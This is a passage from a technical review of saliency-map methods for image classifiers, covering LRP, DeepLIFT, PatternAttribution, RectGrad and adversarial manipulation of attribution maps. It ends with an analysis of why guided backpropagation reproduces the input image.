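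This is a real derivation, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that no score in the map should be negative. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the model as having no contradictory evidence. That is reasonable for their demonstration, in which a network received two handwritten digits side by side and output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The relevance fell mostly on the correct digit. But in a classifier with 1000 competing classes, contradictory evidence is normal. The second assumption applies to networks with more than one hidden layer, where the function that links a unit's relevance to the activations below it is unknown. The method substitutes a model of that function with the same form as in the one-layer case, where the derivation works directly.

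Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, arrived at the same z-plus rule from a theory of visual attention. In their method, a random walk starts at an output unit, such as the one for "elephant", and moves down one layer at a time. It moves to a unit below with probability proportional to that unit's activation times the connecting weight, and never follows a connection with a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it, so the output unit has a starting relevance of 1. Excitation Backprop computes these probabilities in a single backward pass, and ReLU layers again pass them on unchanged.

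Zhang and colleagues wanted to locate objects, but the plain maps weren't specific enough. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. They added a contrastive version, which flips the signs of the elephant unit's weights to make a "non-elephant" unit, computes relevance one layer down for both units, and sends the difference through the rest of the network. The resulting map highlighted the elephant more clearly.

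The contrastive version only partly fixes the problem. In the two-class network, it still gives both classes the same map, with 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₃, because the normalisation removes the size of the weights. A real network has far more units, so the contrast will usually preserve some difference between the maps.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which Shrikumar and colleagues presented in 2017, explains a change in the output rather than the output itself. The user picks a reference input that represents a neutral state, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits on a black background. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the reference and the actual input and divides the difference in output among the differences in input.

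Their example is a network with one hidden unit:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

The output rises with either input until i₁ + i₂ reaches 1, and then stays at 1. With both inputs at 0.3, h is 0.4 and y is 0.6. Raising either input lowers h, which raises y, so the gradient is correctly 1 for each. Guided backpropagation and deconvnet give 0 for both, because the signal arriving at h is −1 and the backward gate discards it.

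With both inputs at 0.8, h is 0 and y is 1. Because the unit is inactive, the gradient, gradient times input, and the basic LRP rule all give zero. Covering up inputs one at a time can also mislead. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves y at 1, making it look as if neither input matters.

DeepLIFT replaces the derivative of a nonlinearity with a ratio of differences. This is the Rescale rule:

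multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

Linear layers keep their weights as multipliers, and multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do in the chain rule. With (0, 0) as the reference, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −0.6 when both inputs are 0.8, a change of −1.6. Its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is −1/−1.6 = 0.625. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input has a total multiplier of 0.625. Each input changes by 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 · 0.625 = 0.5. The two contributions add up to 1, which is exactly the change in y.

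The 0.625 is a soft gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that replaces the ReLU's on-or-off derivative. It equals the ReLU's average slope between the reference and the actual input, so it follows from the network and the reference and needs no tuning.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also removes a sudden jump in attribution. For a ReLU with a bias of −10, gradient times input assigns nothing to x just below x = 10. At x = 10.01, it assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias, although the unit's output is only 0.01. With a reference of 0, the Rescale rule assigns 0.01 to x.

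DeepLIFT's improvement over gradient times input depends on the biases and the reference. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference makes every unit's reference activation zero. The multipliers are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the Rescale rule gives the same result as gradient times input. A different reference can also change the scores completely. In the example above, a reference of (1, 1) gives both inputs a score of 0, because y is 1 there too. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a good reference requires knowledge of the problem. For DNA sequences, they use the background frequencies of the four letters or average over shuffled sequences.

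The Rescale rule can assign zero to an input that affects the output. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). For the inputs 5 and 3, with a reference of (0, 0), the rule assigns 0 to i₁ and 3 to i₂, although the minimum depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which separates the positive and negative changes arriving at a unit. The rule measures the effect of each change with and without the other present, then averages the two results. Here, the +5 from i₁ has an average effect of 3.5 on the ReLU and the −3 from i₂ has an average effect of −1.5, so each input receives a score of 1.5.

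In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels to erase so that the network would classify an 8 as a 3 or a 6. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best, and guided backpropagation discriminated poorly between classes. In simulated DNA, guided backpropagation times input also gave positive scores to one protein's binding pattern when explaining the output for another protein. On the DNA task, however, RevealCancel gave cleaner results when it was used only in the fully connected layer, with the simpler Rescale rule in the convolutional layers, so DeepLIFT users also have to choose between rules. Among the modified rules Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT kept responding properly to the weights of the later layers.

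### Signal, distractor and PatternNet

All of these rules rely on the network's weights to show where the evidence in an input is. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that this fails even for a linear model with two inputs. In their example, the input is the sum of a signal and a distractor:

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1)

The model should recover the number y from two inputs. The first is y + ε and the second is ε, where ε is random interference. The best weights are w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second input from the first leaves exactly y.

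Suppose y is 0.5 and ε is 2, so the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. The part of the input that carries information about y is (0.5, 0). The gradient is (1, −1), which gives both inputs equal importance. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation return the same (1, −1), since the model has no ReLU for their rules to change. The basic LRP rule gives (2.5, −2). These scores add up to 0.5, but they mostly reflect the distractor. If ε rises to 3, they become (3.5, −3) while the output stays the same.

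The weights are a poor guide to the signal because they have to cancel the distractor. If the distractor pointed along (1, −1) instead, the best weights would be (1, 1), even though the signal had not changed. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that finding the signal requires the data as well as the weights. They argue that methods for networks with millions of weights should at least work in this simplest case.

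The gradient's score of −1 for the second input can be defended as correct, because the model uses that input to keep the distractor from affecting the output. Kindermans and colleagues accept that the gradient shows how the model extracts the signal, but object to people reading it as showing the signal itself. This objection is stronger against deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus designed to show the input pattern that caused an activation.

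To estimate the signal, Kindermans and colleagues measure how each input varies together with the unit's output over many examples:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, the first input varies with y and the second doesn't, so a = (1, 0), which is the correct direction. They call this vector the pattern. For units followed by a ReLU, they estimate one pattern from the examples in which the unit was active and another from the rest, because the weights only have to cancel distractors when the unit is active. PatternNet then runs the ordinary backward pass with the patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight multiplied by the matching element of the pattern, which gives (0.5, 0) for the linear example.

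In deep Taylor decomposition, the root point is in effect a guess about the distractor, the part of the input that remains after the signal is removed. The other rules differ in which root they choose. A root at zero treats the whole input as signal and gives the basic LRP rule. A root in the direction of the weights gives the squared-weight rule. PatternAttribution learns the root from data.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on every unit of VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the unit's output from the remainder, which should be difficult if the estimate is good. The weight direction removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. The learned patterns removed much more. This is strong evidence that weights and signals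 point in different directions in a real network, though the patterns had an advantage because they are chosen to do well on this measure.

A second experiment tested whole maps by replacing 9×9 patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patch, and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. PatternAttribution with separate patterns for active and inactive units produced the fastest fall by a large margin. But the version with a single pattern per unit did worse than the basic LRP rule, despite its much better estimates for individual units.

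PatternAttribution can give two networks with identical weights different maps if the patterns come from different datasets. This is appropriate for finding where the signal lies in the data, but it makes the map a less direct description of the network.

### RectGrad

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, returned to guided backpropagation and made its gate stricter. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation a by the backward signal s at that unit. It passes s on only if the product exceeds a threshold:

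pass s if a·s > τ, else 0

The product estimates how much the unit contributes to the logit. Kim and colleagues set the threshold τ separately in each layer, as a percentile of that layer's products. They mostly use the 98th percentile, so only about 2% of units pass a signal. At the input, they multiply the signal by the pixel values and set negative results to zero.

They prove that guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input and cut off at zero in the same way, is the special case τ = 0. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so a·s is positive only when a and s are both positive, which is guided backpropagation's condition. For deconvnet, they add a tiny positive constant to a, which makes it always positive. The product is then positive only when s is, which is deconvnet's condition.

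An example from the RectGrad paper shows why the product of activation and weight is a better criterion than either alone. Let four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and weights 1, 10, −100 and 1000. The first unit has the largest activation, and the fourth has the largest weight but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad would keep the second unit. It would drop the third, which has the largest effect in magnitude, because that effect is negative. RectGrad therefore shares the main limitation of guided backpropagation, the loss of negative signals.

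Kim and colleagues use the threshold to reduce noise. They think gradient maps are grainy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. A patch of background activates some units in each layer, these units let the backward signal through, and repeated multiplication makes the small irrelevant signals grow on the way to the input. Removing weak contributions in every layer should stop this growth, whereas removing weak pixels from the finished map comes too late.

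They supported the hypothesis with experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the first, they covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, against 74.6% for a network trained on the original images. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the gradient map was clearly nonzero there. Kim and colleagues take this as proof that gradient maps can be untruthful, but that conclusion is too strong. When they compared methods on this task, every image had the same patch, and training on a constant patch does nothing to make a network ignore changes in it. The gradient measures how the output would change if a patch pixel changed, so a nonzero value may be correct.

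In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues marked the object in 100 correctly classified images and switched off activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the lead of the correct class much more, so background features matter less to the decision. The hypothesis also requires background features to pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features do, but the only evidence given for this is a visual inspection of activations. Kim and colleagues leave the measurement to future work, so a central step of the explanation remains unconfirmed.

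RectGrad's maps did well in a more demanding test, in which Kim and colleagues removed pixels from the whole dataset and retrained the network. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5408 for gradient times input, 0.5504 for guided backpropagation and 0.5562 for a random order. Lower is better, and these differences are small. RectGrad was notably good at identifying pixels that the network does not need. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the loss was 0.3382 for RectGrad, against 0.3928 for DeepLIFT, 0.4270 for guided backpropagation and 0.4438 for a random order.

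The evidence that RectGrad explains a particular class is weaker. When Kim and colleagues altered images very slightly to change the network's prediction, RectGrad's maps often changed considerably. But the alteration also changes which units are active, which could change a map even if it doesn't depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues later found that randomizing the later layers left RectGrad's maps largely unaffected.

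## Maps that change when the prediction does not, 2017–2019

Smilkov and colleagues had seen the gradient change under faint random noise while the prediction stayed the same. From 2017 on, other groups caused such changes deliberately, first by re-encoding the input and then by attacking the map.

### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in how their inputs are encoded. The second network receives x + m, where m is the same vector for every example. To cancel the shift, its first-layer biases change from b to b − w·m. Each first-layer unit then computes

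w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so all activations and logits stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same too, and they call this requirement input invariance.

The logit 2x₁ − x₂, with no bias, is −1 for the input (1, 3). If the input is shifted by (1, 1) to (2, 4), changing the bias to −1 keeps the logit at 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. The gradient is (2, −1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (2, −3) to (4, −4). The first pair of scores adds up to the logit, while the second adds up to 0 because it leaves out the new bias.

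The experiment used handwritten digits and a fully connected network with three layers of 1024 ReLU units. The first version of the network received pixels between 0 and 1, the second received pixels between −1 and 0, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Those pixels are the black background in the first version and the white strokes of the digit in the second.

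The maps from gradient times input, LRP's basic rule, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline all changed with the encoding. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet all passed the shift test. Kindermans and colleagues group deconvnet with guided backpropagation but show no test of it. It must also pass, because its backward pass uses nothing that the shift changes. RectGrad would fail because it multiplies its final signal by the pixel values, which the shift changes.

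PatternAttribution passed as well, because adding a constant doesn't affect how inputs and outputs vary together. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed the test with a uniform shift, because the baseline, set to the darkest pixel value, shifted with the image. It failed when the shift m was a checkerboard image. Finally, Kindermans and colleagues computed the shift that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat for one digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps of every method in this comparison except PatternAttribution.

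These failures come from the choice of reference. If the user of integrated gradients adds m to both the image and the baseline, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the map. Zero can mean different things in different encodings, so a method that treats zero as "nothing there" gives scores that depend on the preprocessing.

### Searching for the worst small change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the image. They looked for a perturbation δ that changes the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label:

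maximise D(map(x), map(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same label

D measures how different the two maps are. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each takes 300 small steps in the direction that increases D. A ReLU network's gradient is constant except where a ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient's derivative is zero between those points and gives no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when computing the steps. The resulting images also worked against the original ReLU network.

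Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a pre-trained SqueezeNet. For all three methods, random noise with ε = 8 left on average less than 30% of the 1000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1000. Deliberate attacks disturbed the maps far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, an attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, but the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. The researchers also tested deep Taylor decomposition on 100 images, but not guided backpropagation or deconvnet.

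The 30% figure overstates the effect of random noise. The overlap falls when neighbouring pixels swap ranks, even if the map still highlights the same object. Ghorbani and colleagues found that attacks on the centre of mass substantially changed the overall shape of the maps, but random noise did not.

They attribute the fragility partly to the large number of pixels. For a small δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a model with a single nonlinearity, S = g(w·x), every score changes by the relative amount

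(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker who gives each δᵢ the sign of wᵢ makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and spreads evenly over 10,000 inputs, this is 100ε, while random signs typically give about ε. The attacker's tiny changes have a large combined effect because they all push in the same direction. But this model doesn't explain how a map's pattern can move, because all its scores change by the same factor, which leaves a normalised map unchanged. To move the pattern from a truck to a cloud, the attacker must change the balance among many units.

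### Steering a map toward a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can decide what the whole map will look like. Let h be the map, t the target map, g the network's output and x′ the altered image. The attack uses gradient descent on x′ to minimise

L = ‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map toward the target. The second keeps all the outputs close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping only the label the same, and γ sets the balance between them. In one case, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map contained a sentence saying that it had been manipulated.

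Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. LRP used the z-plus rule, with a separate rule for pixels in the first layer. For all six, the manipulated map closely resembled the target and the change to the image was hardly visible. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack on the gradient map worked about as well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

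The attack on the map succeeded against every modified backward rule tested. This is surprising for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when an attack changes the predicted class. The likely reason for the difference is that an attack on the class only needs to change the logits, while the attack on the map searches directly for the ReLU switches that alter it.

### Curvature and softplus smoothing

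Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how a gradient map can change when the prediction does not. The inputs that give the same logit form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the logit constant moves along this surface, so the direction of the gradient can change only if the surface bends. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

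Softplus rounds off the kinks:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

A large β gives nearly a ReLU and a small β gives a gentle bend. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two nearby points on the surface, d is the distance between them along the surface, λ is the largest curvature in the area, and C depends on the weights. The distance along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two points, which gives a nearly invisible change more room to move the map. The theorem limits how far a map can change but doesn't predict how far it will. It also covers only the gradient, although the experiments led Dombrowski and colleagues to expect something similar for the other rules.

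The proposed remedy, β-smoothing, keeps the trained network for predictions but computes the map on a copy that replaces every ReLU with softplus, which has a parameter β. A β of about 1 worked well. Lowering β on a manipulated image restored the original map for all the methods tested. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but these attacks were much less successful. For a one-layer network, β-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. β-smoothing needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

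The small network from the first section, S = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows both the benefit and the drawback. The table compares its maps just before and just after the second unit switches on, which hardly changes the logit.

| Rule | Map at (1, 0.99) | Map at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, −4) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (5, −3.96) | (0, 1.01) |
| Guided backpropagation | (6, −3) | (1, 2) |
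| Deconvnet | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| LRP, z-plus rule | (1.04, 0) | (0.99, 0.02) |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 10 | (2.62, −1.62) | (2.37, −1.37) |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | (1.03, −0.59) | (0.98, −0.56) |

Smoothing removes the jump, but the smoothed maps are gradients of a different function. At β = 1, neither smoothed map is close to the real network's gradient on either side of the switch.

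The other rows show why some rules are steadier than others. Guided backpropagation keeps the forward gate, so its map changes abruptly when the unit switches. The z-plus rule weights each unit by its activation, so a unit that has just switched on receives almost nothing. Gradient times input also gives that unit a small total, 0.05, but splits it into −5 for x₁ and 5.05 for x₂. Deconvnet's map doesn't change, because without pooling layers it doesn't depend on the input.

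### Whether the map was right to change

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves defend the gradient. They argue that it measures the network's sensitivity at one input and that this sensitivity really is different at the altered input, so both maps are correct and the fault lies with the network. The table supports this view. At (1, 0.99), a small increase in x₁ raises the logit, and at (1, 1.01) it has no effect, as the two gradients indicate.

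This is a good defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it is much less convincing for a heatmap presented as the reason for a prediction. A slope that changes completely within a distance too small to see describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the image. The defence also doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the z-plus rule, because their maps are not slopes.

A correct gradient can mislead when it measures changes that never occur in real data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income, and adds 1000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1,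 −1000), and gender now looks unimportant. The new gradient correctly describes how the score would change if an applicant's taxes changed while their income stayed the same, which never happens in this example.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the gradient, gradient times input and a form of LRP. If the data vary in far fewer directions than the input has dimensions, then for any classifier and almost any choice of maps, another classifier gives the same outputs on the data and produces those maps. Their remedy keeps only the part of the map that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers, which makes the discrimination visible again.

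### The network's share and the rule's share

The constant-shift failures come entirely from the rule and its reference, because the two networks have the same outputs and gradients. Failures under noise and attacks come partly from the network and partly from the rule. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) varied both in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one ordinary ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and another with three changes meant to lower its curvature: softplus units, a penalty on large weights, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range and measured the correlation between the maps before and after, defined as their cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean.

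| Method | Ordinary network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP, mainly z-plus | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Retraining the network raised the gradient's correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. Keeping the ordinary network and replacing the gradient with LRP raised it to 0.91. Both the network and the rule affect the correlation, and under random noise the rule had the larger effect. But the 2019 attack had steered LRP maps to a chosen target, so maps that are stable under random noise can still be changed by a deliberately chosen perturbation. A high correlation also doesn't make a map a better explanation, as deconvnet's row in the earlier table shows.

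Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed in 2019 that gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution as β falls. Part of these rules' effect may therefore be to smooth the gradient.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers mostly accept that maps can be manipulated and look for defences. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey describe the problem as well documented. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the same threat by seeking guarantees for individual pixels of a map, whereas earlier defences relied on regularising the network.

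Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, propose another backward rule, Sharing Ratio Decomposition. It treats the activations at one image position as a vector and divides that vector among positions in the layer below, according to how far each contribution extends in the vector's direction. If contributions of (3, 0) and (0, 4) make up the vector (3, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. They report that the method resists targeted manipulation and is more robust than the methods they compared it with. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and the history of the older rules is a reason to wait for someone else to attack the method.

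Other researchers change how the network is trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues for training procedures that keep curvature low without replacing the activation function, which it says can reduce accuracy, or adding explicit curvature penalties, which it says are hard to scale.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* examines adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training made the gradient and integrated gradients steadier under input noise, but they did worse on a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. The gradient's score on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training lowered the score only to 2.54, and networks trained this way still scored worse than normally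 trained ones on all three datasets in the study. Their accuracy was also lower, falling from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a set of ImageNet-style photographs.

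## Why guided backpropagation redraws the image, 2018–2025

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that the picture from a backward pass depends mostly on the ReLU masks and pooling switches, and little on the neuron where the pass starts. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a network with random weights and showed that guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the user selects. The network has not learned to distinguish classes, so nothing in the map can be evidence for one. Redrawing all or part of the input during a backward pass is called input recovery.

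### One convolutional layer with random weights

The proof uses a small network: one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Nie and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Each filter w covers one small patch y of the image at a time and responds with w·y. The logit of a class is

S = Σ v · ReLU(w·y)

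The sum runs over all filter-patch pairs, and v is the class's output weight for each pair. In the backward pass, every pair that gets through the ReLU adds v·w to the map at the patch's position. The map at each patch is therefore a weighted sum of filters.

A filter is active on a patch if it points less than 90 degrees away from it, which is true of about half of all random filters. Each active filter has a part along y and a part perpendicular to y. The perpendicular parts point in all directions equally often, so they cancel in the average. The parts along y are all positive, so they add up. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is

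E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

E stands for the average, and the factor 1(w·y > 0) is the forward gate. The number c/√(2π), about 0.4c, is the average of max(0, t) for a Gaussian variable t with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

The output weights are independent of the filters, so when there are many filters, the map at the patch is proportional to the average output weight that a rule lets through times the average filter it lets through.

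| Rule | Average output weight | Average filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.4c · y/‖y‖ | 0 |
| Deconvnet without pooling | 0.4c | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c · y/‖y‖ | 0.16c² · y/‖y‖ |

With the true gradient, positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the patch cancels out of the sum and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative output weights. The remaining weights have the same positive average for every class, so the map shows the patch regardless of class. Deconvnet also discards the negative output weights, but it has no forward gate, so it adds up filters that point in every direction and average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient and deconvnet maps of this network are approximately Gaussian noise.

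This effect begins to appear with just eight filters. Suppose the filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their opposites, and the patch is (1, 1). Only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are active, and their sum, (2, 2), points in the direction of the patch. If their output weights for some class are 2, −3 and 1, the gradient is (3, −2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives (3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89. With only three active filters, a class with different output weights would still get a somewhat different map, but the differences shrink with hundreds of filters.

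### Each patch divided by its norm

The average in the proof is y/‖y‖, the patch divided by its norm (its length as a vector), so it keeps the pattern within the patch but loses the patch's overall strength. For example, the patches (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) have norms 10 and 0.5, and both become (0.6, 0.8).

Patches overlap, so each pixel of the map receives a contribution from every patch that contains it. The total is the pixel's value multiplied by the sum of 1/‖y‖ over those patches. The map matches the image, up to an overall scale, only if this sum is about the same everywhere, which holds if all patches have roughly equal norms. In photographs, the norms often differ too much for this. If black has the value zero, a patch in shadow has a much smaller norm than a patch of bright sky, so the map brightens the shadow. Shapes remain recognisable because the sum changes gradually from one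 pixel to the next.

Nie and colleagues state their theorem more simply, saying that guided backpropagation recovers the image. They also thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof. Requiring roughly equal norms makes the result less exact, but it doesn't make the map depend on the class, because the norms depend only on the image.

### Why small filters matter

The theorem describes the limit of very many filters. With a limited number, the perpendicular parts don't cancel completely, and the leftover noise grows with the number of values in a patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error of ε requires on the order of p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in a filter, ignoring slower-growing factors. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so by their estimate, on the order of a thousand filters at most are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A unit in a fully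 connected layer covers the whole image, so p is much larger.

They tested this on a 224×224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 random 7×7 filters with a stride of 2, each covering 147 input values at a time. With this network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and deconvnet produced noise. All three methods produced noise with a fully connected network, in which each of the 4,096 hidden units covered all 150,528 input values.

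Nie and colleagues compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one, using an image reduced to 64×64 pixels to keep the computation manageable. The fully connected network's picture improved as the network grew, as the theory predicts, but very slowly. Even with 70,000 hidden units, it was worse than the picture from the convolutional network with 64 filters.

The ratio of filters to input values alone can't explain this result. The large fully connected network had almost six units for each input value, while the small convolutional network had fewer than one filter for every two values in a patch. Overlap between patches probably compensated for much of this gap. With 7×7 filters and steps of 2, a typical pixel belongs to about twelve patches, each with its own output weights, so some of the noise cancels when the contributions add up.

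These results weaken the visual argument for guided backpropagation. A random convolutional network gives a clear picture because it has small filters and a backward gate, so a clear picture is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

### How max-pooling changes deconvnet

Deconvnet lacks the forward gate, but a max-pooling layer can partly replace it. The backward signal goes only to the position of the largest value in each window, and after a ReLU that value is positive unless every value in the window is zero. If the four responses in a 2×2 window were independent and each was zero half the time, all four would be zero in only one window in 16. This happens somewhat more often in practice because neighbouring patches overlap, which makes their responses related. Still, a position that receives a signal was usually active, so deconvnet mostly adds filters that point toward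 their patches.

Nie and colleagues go further and treat a position as winning if and only if it was active, which turns deconvnet's formula into the one for guided backpropagation. This approximation is rough, because a 2×2 pooling window contains two active positions on average but only one winner. They acknowledge that a position can be active without winning or win without being active, so deconvnet with pooling never recovers the input perfectly, and they suggest that this may explain the strange textures in its pictures. Losing some active filters need not ruin the recovery, because the filters that win at a patch tend to respond to it strongly and point more directly toward it.

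The experimental results were consistent with this account. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network, deconvnet's map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The gradient map remained noise, and the guided backpropagation map changed little.

### Deep and trained networks

The proof covers one convolutional layer. For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the backward signal reaching the first layer's output again consists of roughly independent Gaussian values with mean zero. If so, these values can replace the output weights in the earlier calculation, and the result hardly depends on depth.

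This step is a questionable approximation because it ignores how each weight affects whether the unit above is active. That effect is tiny for each unit, but it is also what makes active filters point toward their patch in the one-layer proof. Summed over many units, it should push the backward signal toward the layer's activations instead of leaving it at mean zero. This would help recovery, so the conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it is flawed.

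In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of the cat in the input image, while the gradient produced noise. The results were broadly similar in both a random and a trained ResNet-50, except that the maps also contained grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that the shortcut connections cause the textures but leave the question open.

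Trained weights need a different argument because they are no longer independent Gaussian numbers. Nie and colleagues observe that trained filters cover only some of the possible directions. Patches that point away from every filter fall into what they call a dead zone, where the forward gate blocks the signal. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so flat patches tend to disappear there, and later layers remove further patterns. They therefore expect guided backpropagation to recover only part of the image, with the trained convolutional layers determining which parts.

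Nie and colleagues then need to explain why the surviving parts are the same for every class. They plotted histograms of the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16. Because the two histograms looked very similar, they concluded that the modified gradients of any two units in this layer are almost the same picture, F(x). Guided backpropagation combines these pictures with non-negative weights, so every class would get a multiple of F(x), and scaling would make the maps identical.

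The final step is sound, but the one before it isn't, because a histogram shows how often each weight occurs and not which lower unit it belongs to. Units with weights (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2) have the same histogram, but guided backpropagation sends a positive signal from the first only to lower unit 1, and from the second only to lower unit 3. Similar histograms therefore don't imply similar maps. In the 2018 paper, the case for trained networks depends on experiments. Sixt and colleagues later pointed to rank-one collapse, which doesn't rely on matching histograms. A product of non-negative matrices tends to send every starting signal in nearly the same direction.

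### How much the maps depend on the class

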